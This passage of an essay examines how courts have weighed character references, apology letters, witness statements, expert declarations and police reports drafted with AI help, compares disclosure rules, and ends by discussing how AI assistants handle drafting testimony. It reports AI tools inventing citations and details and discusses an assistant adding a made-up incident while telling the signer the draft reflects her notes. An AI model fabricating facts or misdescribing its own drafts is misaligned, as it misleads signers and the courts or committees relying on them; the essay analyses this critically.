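Judges often have to explain how much weight they gave a statement, which admissions committees rarely do for letters. Since 2024, several judges have explained in court how they assessed a statement that AI had helped to write. Judges can also question the signer or the signer's lawyer about the statement.

### Letters to a sentencing judge

Majad Khan pleaded guilty in the Australian Capital Territory to obtaining property by deception. He and two others had agreed to buy e-cigarettes for $63,600 and handed over envelopes of paper made to look like cash. At his sentencing in 2024, his lawyer submitted several character references, including one from his brother, which the Law Society Journal quotes at length. The brother wrote that he had known Majad "both personally and professionally for an extended period". He praised Majad's "strong aversion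 to disorder" and his efforts to keep the streets and driveways clean.

The letter's language made the judge, David Mossop, suspicious. He would have expected a brother to mention the relationship, and he thought the repetitive, unspecific praise for cleaning strongly suggested a large language model. Khan's counsel said the brother had used computer translation instead. Mossop accepted that something might have been lost in translation, but he considered translation software undesirable too, because it may not reproduce the subtleties of what someone says. Nobody gave evidence of how the brother had produced the letter. According to a summary of the judgment, SemantisAI's *DPP v Khan [2024] ACTSC 19*, Mossop gave the letter little weight.

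Some lawyers have read the ruling too broadly. Brown and Jones (2024), in *The case against ChatGPT*, write that Mossop held that courts must give very little weight to references likely to have been written with AI. But in the passages quoted from the judgment, he called such references "clearly inappropriate" because a court struggles to work out what weight, if any, to give them. He said that lawyers should find out whether a language model wrote or rewrote a reference, and be able to tell the court. If Khan's lawyer had known what the brother typed in, Mossop could have taken that into account.

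A judge's suspicion is weak evidence that AI wrote something, since the recruiters and physicians who tried to identify ChatGPT's letters did little or no better than chance. Khan's brother could have produced much the same letter by copying a template. But a reference that could describe any tidy person is of little use to a court, whoever wrote it. It is also impossible to tell how much the letter hurt Khan's case, since he had other references and received a suspended sentence and a fine.

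In February 2026, Judge Tom Gilbert was sentencing Michae Ngaire Win in Christchurch, New Zealand. Win had burned down the house she rented and later bitten a police officer. She had submitted two letters of apology, one to the judge and one to the victims, which Gilbert called "nicely written", as LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Suspecting that AI had written them, he typed "draft me a letter for a judge expressing remorse for my offending" into two AI tools. He told the court that Win's letters were plainly AI-generated, "albeit with tweaks around the edges", according to ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*. When her lawyer asked her, Win admitted that she had used AI to "help".

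Without that admission, the match would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because letters of remorse resemble one another anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of such letters are AI drafts, and that 95% of the AI drafts and 40% of the others look like a chatbot's work. A letter that looks like a chatbot's would then have a 70% chance of being an AI draft, up from 50%. Gilbert may have seen a much closer match than this, but to measure how strong the evidence was, he would have needed to compare letters he knew people had written themselves.

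Win's lawyer argued that some defendants can't find the right words and shouldn't be blamed for getting help. Gilbert partly agreed. Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* quotes him saying that he didn't think poorly of Win and that AI "is actually a good tool". But he said that using it for an apology "undermines the sentiments", and that a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere" in judging whether remorse is genuine. The prosecutor accepted that Win might still be remorseful, but objected that AI had spared her the effort of writing.

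Gilbert reduced the sentence by 5% for remorse, half of what the defendant's lawyer had asked for, and said even this might seem "reasonably generous", according to the transcript quoted in Futurism's *Show Remorse*. He started from 45 months and took off another 15% for her guilty pleas and 20% for her background and mental health, which left 27 months. The full 10% for remorse would have reduced the sentence to just under 25 months.

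The difference of about two months may not be due to the use of AI, because Gilbert might have allowed only 5% even if Win had written the letters entirely herself. Win had offered to pay reparation but had saved nothing towards it, and by her own account she had taken delight in telling the officer she bit that she had AIDS.

### Help with grammar in a witness statement

In the High Court of Justice's *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (2026), two brothers without lawyers disagreed about whether their father should be cremated in England, as William wanted, or buried in France, as Jason wanted. Jason and his former wife Lucie, who gave evidence for him, each said in their witness statements that a "digital assistant", which was ChatGPT, had given them limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation. They said that they had each written a first draft and uploaded it, and that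 ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

That would be surprising, because correcting someone's grammar usually means changing a word somewhere. Judge Klein had other objections. Both witnesses were sophisticated and had a spellchecker, and an earlier court order had set out how to structure their statements, so he saw no good reason for them to use ChatGPT. He also thought "digital assistant" was an odd name for an AI tool, and Jason couldn't satisfactorily explain why he had chosen it. Klein couldn't rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase, or that Jason had used it to obscure what he had done. The court also didn't have the first drafts. Klein therefore couldn't be sure that the statements satisfied the own-words rule, and he treated both witnesses' evidence with caution.

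Klein had already begun to distrust Jason because of a recorded telephone call in which Jason made unfounded claims about William and British care homes, distressing their frail and confused father. The use of ChatGPT reinforced that distrust. With Lucie, it was the only reason Klein gave for caution.

The caution may not have changed the result. Jason and Lucie both said the father had repeatedly asked to be buried in France, but Klein rejected this because nothing corroborated it. He rejected William's account of a conversation with the father for the same reason. He ordered a burial in England, which neither brother had proposed.

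If Jason and Lucie hadn't mentioned ChatGPT, Klein might never have asked about it. They suffered something like the disclosure penalty in the experiments, but their disclosure was also vague and they didn't back it up. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* warns that once AI has worked on a statement, a court may be unable to tell whether it only polished the wording or influenced the content. That is true when only the final version exists, but if Klein had been given the first drafts, he could have compared them with the final statements line by line.

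### An expert's declaration

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and first author of the paper that defined AI-mediated communication, was an expert witness for Minnesota's attorney general, who was defending a state law against election deepfakes. The declaration Hancock signed under penalty of perjury contained invented citations.

Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reports that the people challenging the law discovered the problem when a link didn't work and they found that the article didn't exist. Hancock then admitted that his declaration cited two nonexistent articles and named the wrong authors for a third. He had used GPT-4o to help draft it and hadn't verified the citations the model gave him. He explained in detail how this had happened and said he still stood by the substance of the declaration.

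In *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided in January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that Hancock had cited fake sources unintentionally and commended him for promptly conceding the mistake. She still excluded his whole declaration and refused to consider a corrected version, because citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She found it particularly troubling that he usually checked the references in his academic articles with software but hadn't done so for a document signed under penalty of perjury.

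Provinzino didn't object to using AI for research. Like Mossop, she thought lawyers might now have to ask their witnesses whether they had used it. She added that lawyers might also have to ask how the witnesses had checked the results.

A federal court in Tacoma, Washington, excluded another expert in August 2026 because the expert's report cited academic articles that AI had invented, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). Courts may catch invented citations more often than other inventions, such as conversations that never happened, simply because an opponent can look citations up.

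### Police reports

Some companies sell AI systems that draft police reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes three designs, in which the officer types in the relevant facts, answers the system's questions aloud, or lets the system work from body-camera recordings. In each case, the officer reviews the draft, makes any changes and signs it. The ACLU of Missouri, a civil liberties group that opposes the practice, says that the best-known product, sold by Axon, writes a first-person narrative from the audio, and that the officer then swears to its truth.

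Officers who type in their own observations are much like the supervisor working from her notes. But when a report is drafted from a recording, the officer may contribute very little. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a law review article, describes officers filling in the blanks for a few facts and submitting the edited version. A court that has both the report and the recording may think they confirm each other, when the report is mostly a retelling of the recording. An officer's memory is worth having as separate evidence because the officer may have noticed things the camera missed.

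In Chicago, a body camera recorded an immigration agent using ChatGPT to write a report. Judge Sara Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2025) was deciding whether agents had used unconstitutional force against protesters and journalists. In a footnote to her opinion, she wrote that the agent had given ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asked it to compile a narrative. With so little to go on, ChatGPT would have had to leave out much of what happened or make it up.

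Ellis wrote that, to the extent that agents used ChatGPT for their use-of-force reports, this "further undermines their credibility" and might explain the inaccuracies. Her footnote gives no explanation from the agent and doesn't trace any particular error to ChatGPT. She already had stronger grounds to distrust the agents, whether or not they had used ChatGPT, because videos contradicted their reports. For example, agents wrote that a cyclist had thrown a bicycle at them, but the video showed agents taking a protester's bicycle and throwing it aside.

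The footnote accompanies a passage about a government witness named Parra, who had been in the field with the agents only four or five times during the operation. Parra had based much of his declaration on the agents' reports, and Ellis decided she couldn't rely on his generalisations. If ChatGPT adds an invented detail to an agent's report and the agent doesn't notice, an official who wasn't there may repeat it in a declaration to a court.

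An appeals court vacated Ellis's findings in March 2026, along with her order restricting the agents, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*. The court was concerned about how broad the order was and didn't want future litigants to rely on her findings. The summary of the decision mentions no disagreement with what she wrote about ChatGPT.

### The cases nobody notices

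Someone noticed the AI help in all of these cases, usually because of careless use or luck. A signer who checks the citations and cuts the stock phrases may leave no sign of AI use. Reported cases therefore probably make AI-drafted statements look less reliable than they usually are. But they also leave out the fabrications nobody caught, so they can't show how often AI drafting misleads a court.

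The English criminal case *R v FGD* (2026) shows that the discovery of AI coaching can depend on chance. According to Reed Smith, a complainant who was challenged in cross-examination about where they had been on the night in question produced screenshots in reply. This led to an order for an examination of their phone, which revealed practice cross-examination questions that AI had written, with suggested answers. The Court of Appeal treated this as forbidden coaching. Courts rely on cross-examination to find out what a witness can say without a prepared text, but here AI had helped the witness prepare for it.

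*The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements*, a barrister's article from Doughty Street Chambers, doubts that either people or software can reliably tell whether, and how much, AI helped with a legal document. Without an admission, a clear record of the drafting or some obvious sign, the parties may end up in a costly side dispute about who wrote what. Even a perfect AI detector couldn't have shown Klein whether ChatGPT had changed the meaning of Lucie's evidence or only the punctuation.

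Courts also accept some AI-drafted statements. The law firm CMS reports that a freelancer won a claim over unpaid fees at trial in May 2026 using witness statements prepared by Garfield AI, an authorised English law firm built on AI. A human barrister presented the case. Garfield AI takes only small claims, for which the rules on witness statements are much less strict.

The Lady Chief Justice, England's most senior judge, told a parliamentary committee that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers more helpful than unassisted ones, according to CMS. This is consistent with caution about AI-drafted witness statements, because a judge can check a legal argument against the law and the cases it cites, but only the witness knows what they saw.

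### Why the judges had doubts

The judges questioned whether the statements were true, whose words they were, whether the signer was sincere, and whether the signer had been open about using AI. The two philosophical accounts of testimony treat these doubts differently.

| Doubt | Main cases | On the evidential view | On the assurance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Kohls, the Chicago reports | Invention makes the whole statement a less reliable sign of the truth | The signer gave an assurance without taking enough care |
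| Whose words are they? | Khan, Godwin | The wording reveals less about the signer, and the draft may have altered the facts | No objection if the signer checked and endorsed every claim |
| Is the signer sincere? | Christchurch | A letter that took no effort is poor evidence of remorse | The signer can still mean what the letter says, but only if she has made its words her own |
| Is the signer open about the tool? | Godwin | Someone who hides one thing may hide others | The signer has to answer honestly for how the statement came about |

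Mossop's reasoning in Khan fits the evidential view closely. He couldn't tell how much the brother's letter showed about Khan because he didn't know how it had been written. He didn't find that the praise in it was false or that the brother would refuse to stand by it.

Klein's worry about Lucie's wording is also easier to explain on the evidential view. If Lucie read the final version and believed every sentence, she met the assurance view's conditions for a signer, since she also gave evidence in court and could answer for the statement. But a witness's own phrasing can show how much she remembers and how sure she is, and a redraft may remove those signs without her noticing. The Witness Evidence Working Group had the same concern about statements drafted by lawyers.

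Kohls gives more support to the assurance view. Provinzino excluded the declaration even assuming its substance was accurate, and stressed that signing under penalty of perjury is supposed to make people careful. Someone who holds the evidential view could reply that an expert who didn't check his citations may not have checked other things either. But Provinzino also thought experts should face consequences for citing fake sources, as lawyers do, and that reason doesn't depend on what Hancock's declaration was worth. Such strictness can make later declarations more reliable, even if it sometimes excludes accurate evidence.

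The two letters in the Christchurch case had different purposes. Gilbert needed evidence of Win's state of mind, and he could also consider how she had behaved since the fire. Win owed the victims an apology, and a sentencing judge can't decide for them whether a letter written with ChatGPT's help counts as one.

Being open about using AI helped the signers only to a limited extent. Hancock's prompt admission persuaded the judge that he was honest but didn't save his declaration. Win admitted using AI only when asked, and Gilbert didn't hold the use itself against her. Jason Godwin volunteered that he had used it, but his wording made Klein wonder what he was hiding.

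Klein gave no weight to two documents in the same case, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. One was a letter to a French court that the father had signed a month before he died. William said at first that he had only been present when it was prepared, and later that he had typed it at his father's dictation and suggested perhaps three phrases. Klein was sure that William had composed it alone, and wasn't satisfied that the father had understood it. The other was a witness statement from Natalie Jones, who had known the father since 2011. It lacked a proper statement of truth and, more importantly, she didn't come to court, so Jason couldn't cross-examine her. Jason and Lucie had used ChatGPT but came to court and answered questions, and Klein treated their evidence with caution rather than rejecting it.

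## Disclosure rules and substitutes for prose

Mossop and Klein had to work out afterwards what AI had done to a statement, without an earlier draft to compare it with. Some courts now tell witnesses in advance what help they may use and what they must declare. These rules differ mainly in whether they protect the wording of a statement or its substance.

### Rules about wording

The Supreme Court of New South Wales' Practice Note SC Gen 23 took effect in February 2025, and the court has updated it since. Under the January 2025 text, nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each of these documents must also state that nobody used AI in these ways. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the same rules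 for that court.

Software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, translates or formats doesn't count as generative AI under the note. Witnesses may also use AI for work "merely preparatory" to drafting. So a neighbour writing to a Sydney court about a man awaiting sentence can dictate and spellcheck her letter, but she can't ask an AI assistant to tidy a clumsy paragraph. She could presumably let the assistant interview her first and then write the letter herself. A question such as "Would you call him devoted to your mother?" might shape her evidence more than tidying a paragraph would.

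English courts were already trying to limit lawyers' influence on witnesses. The own-words rule applies throughout the civil courts, and Practice Direction 57AC, in force since April 2021, adds stricter requirements for trials in the Business and Property Courts. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Practice Direction aimed to cut costs and reduce lawyers' part in drafting. A solicitor may still write the statement, but must take its content from a record of what the witness said, avoid leading questions, and sign a certificate. Fieldfisher's *An Overview of Trial Witness Statement Requirements* explains that the statement sets out the evidence the witness would otherwise give orally. "Own words" therefore means that the judge should read roughly what the witness would have said in court, even if someone else wrote the statement.

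In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposed that trial statements that lawyers help to prepare include a declaration that AI had not generated the content. The declaration would list the same five kinds of change as the New South Wales note, including rephrasing. The Council acknowledged that a solicitor might use AI to better express what a witness had said, as solicitors might do themselves, but thought this went beyond what Practice Direction 57AC permits.

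### Rules about substance

The council's working group was less sure by June. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* quotes an update in which the group recognised that many worries about AI concerned long-standing problems with preparing evidence. The group asked whether statements of truth, disclosure obligations and cross-examination might already be enough. Local Government Lawyer reported that it was also considering whether a duty to disclose would help the courts or only complicate their work.

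The final report, published in October 2026, recommends that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the "substantive content" of their statements, according to the wording quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The working group stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI, not with the use itself or the tool. Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) notes that the declaration would not prevent the use of any particular tool. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would still have to turn the recommendation into a rule.

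The table shows whether a truthful person could sign each declaration after various kinds of help. The last column is an interpretation, since the proposed rule isn't yet in force.

| Help with the statement | New South Wales | Council's interim proposal | Council's final proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning | No | No | Probably |
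| Rephrasing that strengthens a claim | No | No | No |
| Drafting from the witness's own notes | No | No | Doubtful |
| Sorting the witness's emails by date before drafting | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Adding an incident nobody mentioned | No | No | No |

The working group said it wanted witnesses to give evidence in their own words, but its test doesn't quite ensure this. If a witness writes "I reckon he'd had a few" and an assistant changes it to "I believe he had been drinking", the words are no longer hers, though the substance is much the same. The judge loses a little of what her phrasing would have revealed, which was part of Klein's worry in Godwin. But the test does cover the more serious danger that she ends up giving evidence that isn't hers.

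Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers complain they can't tell what counts as influence, and fear that even routine preparation and research could fall within the rule. Suppose an AI assistant sorts a witness's old emails by date, and seeing them in order reminds her of a meeting she had forgotten. Her memory is real, and a solicitor who showed her the same emails would have had the same effect. An opposing barrister could still argue that AI had influenced her evidence.

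Dropping the word "influenced" would leave a gap, though. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a criminal case in which a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot a victim's interview and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible. The statement drew on what the victim had said, so a rule against invented content might not have caught it. The rule committee could define influence as a change in what the witness claims, how sure she is of it or how much weight she gives it. The sorted emails would then be harmless unless the assistant had also told her what they proved.

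### Why experts disclose and lawyers need not

A witness of fact testifies from memory, and an AI assistant has no memory of the event. Any substance it supplied isn't the witness's evidence, so it makes sense to ask her to declare that it supplied none. An expert contributes a method and a judgement, and AI can be a proper part of the method. The New South Wales note gives the examples of analysing sound or video and searching very large sets of data. Requiring experts to declare that they used no AI would keep useful work out of court. If they instead explain how they used it, the other side can test that work.

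The final English report therefore recommends that experts disclose when AI has generated or influenced the substance of their reports. Joanna Smith, a High Court judge who helped to lead the working group, expects the declaration to cover the expert's methodology and why AI was suitable, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases, according to So (2026), in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*. The interim report had proposed that experts always name their tools. Under much stricter rules in New South Wales, an expert needs the court's permission before using AI to draft any part of a report, and must then identify the parts AI helped with and normally attach a record of the prompts.

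The interim report cites a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon in which 20% of 525 respondents had used AI in their work as expert witnesses. The council also worried that undisclosed use would give some experts an unfair advantage over others. Smith thought the main danger was that experts would let a machine form their opinions. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), which So describes, an independent social worker had used Copilot in assessing a parent and relatives who might care for a child. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the report and couldn't give the evidence considerable weight. The court had wanted the social worker's professional judgement of these people, much as an admissions committee wants a supervisor's judgement of her student.

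Lawyers' written arguments contain no testimony of this kind, and a judge can check them. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, added that its members already answer to a regulator for what they write. Dechert, a law firm, reports a strong consensus among consultation respondents that formal documents setting out a party's case need no new rule. The final report reached the same conclusion. It also rejected a general duty on lawyers to name the AI tools they use, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The interim report had cautioned that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the tool.

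Other courts require more from lawyers. In New South Wales, a lawyer who uses AI for written submissions must confirm that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant, and may not rely on AI alone to check. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires that the use of generative AI to prepare a brief be disclosed on its first page. This disclosure alerts the judge to be careful, but the New South Wales rule is more useful because it makes the lawyer check the citations.

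### Applications and police reports

Few referees outside court sign anything as formal as an affidavit, but application services have set similar rules for what candidates write about themselves. The Common Application, which many American universities use, counts it as fraud to present the "substantive content or output" of an AI system as one's own original work. The application service for American medical schools has applicants certify that their final text truly reflects their own work, though it allows mentors, advisers or AI tools to help with brainstorming, proofreading or editing. It allows the same kinds of help from advisers and AI tools, whereas the New South Wales note lets a solicitor work on a witness's prose in ways that AI may not.

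Neither declaration covers the referee. A university that adapted the medical schools' approach could ask referees to certify that they know the candidate from their own dealings, that each observation is true, and that they chose the assessment themselves. The supervisor who writes in halting English could sign this after an assistant had turned her notes into fluent prose, but her colleague couldn't honestly sign it for a letter she hadn't read. The certification would also directly cover what the committee relies on, unlike a statement about AI use.

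California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police reports written wholly or partly by AI to disclose this. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The police department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from.

The label alone would do little, because it would be the same for a report with one AI-written sentence and a report that AI drafted entirely from a recording. The first draft is more useful. If the AI wrote that the suspect was holding a knife and the officer changed it to a phone, a defence lawyer can see that the officer was reading carefully. If the report is identical to the draft, including a mistake that is obvious from the footage, the lawyer can ask whether the officer read it at all.

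### What the declarations would catch

A declaration is useful only if somebody can check it or signers fear that somebody might. It can also discourage innocent help, make things harder for people who write in a second language or have a disability, and penalise those who answer honestly.

| Rule | Can it be checked? | Does it catch harmless help? | Does it burden second-language and disabled signers? | Does it punish the honest? |
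|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative declaration about wording | Rarely, without drafts or chat records | Yes, including harmless rephrasing | Yes, if they need more than translation or grammar | Yes, since a liar can sign it freely |
| Negative declaration about substance | Rarely, and "influenced" is disputed | Less often | Less, if clear wording is allowed | Yes, while the scrupulous can't tell what to admit |
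| Expert's account of how AI was used | Mostly, by questioning the method | Seldom | Little | Somewhat, if judges distrust any use |
| Lawyer's responsibility for an argument | Yes, by checking the citations | No | No | No |
| Police label with the first draft kept | Yes | Yes, as the label covers slight use | Little | Little, because records also expose those who hide it |

Checking a negative declaration means looking for evidence of something the signer denies. The parties might search her devices, and Reed Smith warns that using AI could expose a witness to a more intrusive examination than the case would otherwise need. Keeping the early material is less burdensome. The Civil Justice Council's interim report noted that AI-drafted statements could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or recordings of their interviews with witnesses. With those records, a judge could make the comparison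 that Klein couldn't, whether a person or a machine drafted the statement.

An unclear declaration can be worthless as evidence and still do harm. In a made-up group of 100 witnesses, 40 used no AI, 40 had AI rephrase sentences without changing their meaning, and 20 let it shape their evidence. Each must declare whether AI "influenced" their statement. Of the 40 who only had sentences rephrased, 20 are scrupulous and say it did, while only 5 of the 20 whose evidence AI shaped admit it.

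The judge then receives 25 admissions, of which 5 (20%) come from witnesses whose evidence AI shaped. Of the 75 clean declarations, 15 (also 20%) come from witnesses who hid that AI shaped their evidence. The disclosures therefore don't help the judge decide whose evidence to trust. If the judge still treats everyone who admits using AI with caution, the disclosure penalty falls on 20 witnesses who had only harmless help and misses the 15 who hid AI's influence.

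Now suppose that the rule plainly exempts harmless rephrasing, and that everyone else behaves as before. The judge gains most from the 5 admissions, which now all come from witnesses whose evidence AI shaped. Of the 95 clean declarations, 15 (about 16%) are false. Having to sign a declaration may also deter some witnesses from letting AI shape their evidence. If 10 of those 15 witnesses feared prosecution enough to rewrite their statements themselves, only 5 of the 95 clean declarations would be false.

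In New South Wales, a witness who speaks no English can write her statement in Vietnamese and have software translate it, because the note exempts translation. A witness who speaks some English but writes it badly may have her grammar corrected, but she can't ask an assistant to make an unclear passage clear, because that is rephrasing, so she might do better to write in her first language. English court practice, by contrast, requires a translator to sign to certify that a translated statement is accurate, which software can't do. In its interim report, the council asked whether to allow publicly available machine translation if the witness names the tool, so that the other side can check the result against the original.

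People with disabilities face a similar gap. Transcription helps someone who can't type, and the interim report exempted accessibility software as long as it doesn't generate substance. But someone whose brain injury makes it hard to build sentences may need an assistant to turn a few words into a proposed sentence, which she then confirms or rejects. A declaration about wording rules out this help even if every fact is hers, while one about substance leaves room for it, especially if she keeps the words she started from.

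### Ratings, calls and endorsements

Committees can avoid many of these problems by asking for less prose. In Heller and Kessler's study, supervisors only chose ratings, and employers still learned something from the letters that software built from them. The form that American emergency medicine programmes introduced in the 1990s has asked referees to rank an applicant against others and to report how many applicants they placed in each rank the year before, so readers can see inflation. If a referee put 12 of 20 students in the top tenth, her highest rating means only that a student was among her best 12.

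A form can also have referees state directly whether they would call the student the best in the peer group and whether they have any reservations, the few things that distinguished students at the military medical school. Because choosing a rating never took much effort, AI can't make it much easier. A referee can still have an assistant pick the ratings from a CV, or tick "excellent" for everyone. The form doesn't disadvantage referees who write badly, and nobody has to disclose using AI. But it leaves out details like the error in the dataset unless it has space for one checkable incident.

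A committee can recover such details by telephoning referees. But calling three referees for each of 400 applicants, at ten minutes a call, would take 200 hours. Calling only the referees of 40 shortlisted applicants would take 20 hours, so calls work best late in the process. Calls are also hard for referees who are deaf or not fluent in the committee's language. The committee could send them written questions and allow them an interpreter or assistant, as long as they answer about incidents they have seen.

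Some communities have replaced the letter with a bare endorsement. arXiv, the free archive where scientists post papers before peer review, already required newcomers to have one, but an email address at a university or research institute was often enough. Since January 2026, a newcomer has needed either a personal endorsement from an established author or both an institutional address and authorship of an earlier paper in the same field on arXiv.

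The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto released a similar system, Vouch, in 2026 for open-source projects, in which strangers propose changes to shared code. Hashimoto argued that the effort of understanding a project used to filter out many poor contributions, and that AI tools had removed this barrier. A project that uses Vouch can refuse contributions from people no trusted member has vouched for. Members can also denounce people, and projects can use one another's lists.

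Neither system needs to establish who wrote what. An endorsement takes only a moment to give, so both systems rely on the endorser's reputation alone. An endorser risks considerable embarrassment in a project where everyone can see who vouched for a bad contributor, but less on a huge archive where the endorser may never hear of the newcomer again.

These systems burden people without contacts rather than people who write poorly. According to Paterson, nobody can properly vouch for a stranger, so an honest endorser has to turn away capable people she has never dealt with. A capable newcomer could once have got in by sending careful work to strangers, but now she first has to find someone willing to get to know her.

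## What an AI assistant should do when asked to draft

Courts and admissions offices write rules for signers, but many signers will never read those rules. An AI assistant asked to draft is involved while the signer is still deciding what to write, and its developer can shape what it does at that stage.

### Whose assertion is a draft?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both parties know doesn't directly express the speaker's own views, such as a claim in a persuasive essay a user has requested. Claude's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions. A reference that Claude drafts in the supervisor's voice seems to count as performative,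 because she and Claude both know that "I have supervised him for two years" is not a claim about Claude.

Drafting the letter is therefore not lying. Askell and colleagues leave the question of whether Claude should help with a misleading letter to its principles on avoiding harm. They don't want Claude to produce deceptive documents or help people who are trying to deceive. They compare it to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". The committee's interests therefore count, even though it isn't one of Claude's "principals", the people whose instructions Claude acts on. Claude should consider how likely and how severe a possible harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. Neither the committee nor the other applicants consented to a false reference.

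The invented freezer incident doesn't fit the performative category well, because the supervisor believes the draft contains only what she supplied and so doesn't share the assistant's understanding that the incident is made up. Assistants also tend to return a draft with a short message, such as "Here is a letter based on your notes". That message is a sincere assertion to the supervisor, and the invented incident makes it false, though it is a lie only if the assistant in some sense knows it is false. Askell and colleagues generally hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user requests, and the supervisor didn't ask for the incident.

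OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a different test, under which an assistant that supplies made-up unemployment figures isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. By that test, an assistant doesn't lie to a student who asks it to invent a heroic anecdote about him. But the committee that reads the anecdote expects the truth, so the test can't show that the assistant should write it.

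OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026 with one organised around five values, which it presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these values is care, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) includes attending to the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. A court's ban on AI-worded evidence is presumably such a norm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't help with difficult cases. A letter whose facts are true but whose warmth was supplied by the AI is one such difficult case.

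Both companies warn that their models may not fully follow these documents. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A supervisor therefore can't rely on the published rules to keep an invented incident out of her letter.

### What should go into the draft

What the assistant writes matters more than whether the signer mentions the assistant, because disclosure can't make a false letter true. An assistant that drafts testimony should start by asking what the signer knows. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband. The approved response asks about the tone and any special memories, while the disapproved one is a finished card to "[Husband's Name]" about all the beautiful moments the couple has shared. OpenAI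 objects that a generic card is of little use to the user, and a generic reference also contains no evidence.

The supervisor's assistant might ask her how long she has known the student, how he found the error in the dataset, which other students she is comparing him with, and whether she has any reservations. It should ask about reservations because they are among the few informative parts of a letter.

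A busy referee may want a draft now rather than after a round of questions. OpenAI recommended that an assistant usually attempt the task and, if possible in the same response, tell the user what information would improve the result. For a reference, an assistant can write a draft from the information it has and mark the gaps.

| The supervisor's note | What the assistant can write | What goes too far |
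|---|---|---|
| Ran the weekly seminar for a year | "He ran our weekly seminar for a year." | "He transformed our weekly seminar." |
| Found an error in a published dataset | "He found an error in a published dataset [which one, and how?]." | "His rigour is exceptional." |
| Finished his thesis on time | "He finished his thesis on time." | "He has never missed a deadline." |
| Nothing about working with others | "[Have you seen him help a colleague? If not, leave this out.]" | The night with the broken freezer |

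A marked gap is also safer than an invention if the supervisor skims the draft. A bracketed question left in the letter will embarrass her, but it will show the committee that she hadn't read the letter properly, whereas the invented freezer incident would mislead them without any warning.

The right-hand column shows that an assistant can exaggerate without making anything up. If a student submitted his thesis on time, an assistant might naturally expand that into "He has never missed a deadline," though his supervisor may know of three he missed. Askell and colleagues give the related example of a user who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay and probably doesn't want the content changed much. Similarly, a referee who asks for "a more professional tone" probably doesn't want "good" changed to "outstanding" in describing her student. If the assistant thinks a stronger word might fit,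 it can ask her whether she would defend it over the phone.

The letter's length should also depend on how much the referee has supplied. An assistant could tell her that she has given it enough material for four sentences, and that a full page would be mostly padding. If she is keeping the letter short as a warning, like the teacher in Grice's example, the assistant should leave her four sentences as they are.

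Before she signs, the assistant should ask her to confirm each claim. But she may click "yes" twelve times without reading. OpenAI warned that requiring approval for trivial actions could get users of AI agents into the habit of approving everything. It would be better to show each factual sentence beside the note it came from, put any sentence without a note at the top, and ask how she knows it. An assistant with access to her email shouldn't send the letter until she has confirmed every claim.

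Some users will explicitly ask the assistant to make something up. The assistant should leave the invention out and say so. Askell and colleagues call an assistant that does this a "transparent conscientious objector", which need not give reasons but doesn't silently hand over a weakened version. None of this applies to a sample letter for a writing class, because nobody will sign it and no committee will rely on it.

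### The same habit in millions of letters

A ghostwriter who makes up anecdotes can mislead only the readers of that ghostwriter's letters, but an AI assistant drafts so many letters that it can mislead far more people even if it makes up stories much less often. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ghostwriter produces 200 letters a year and makes up a story in a fifth of them, which is 40 false letters. Suppose also that an assistant drafts two million letters a year and makes up a story in one in a hundred, which is 20,000 false letters. If signers catch three in four of those, 5,000 still go out.

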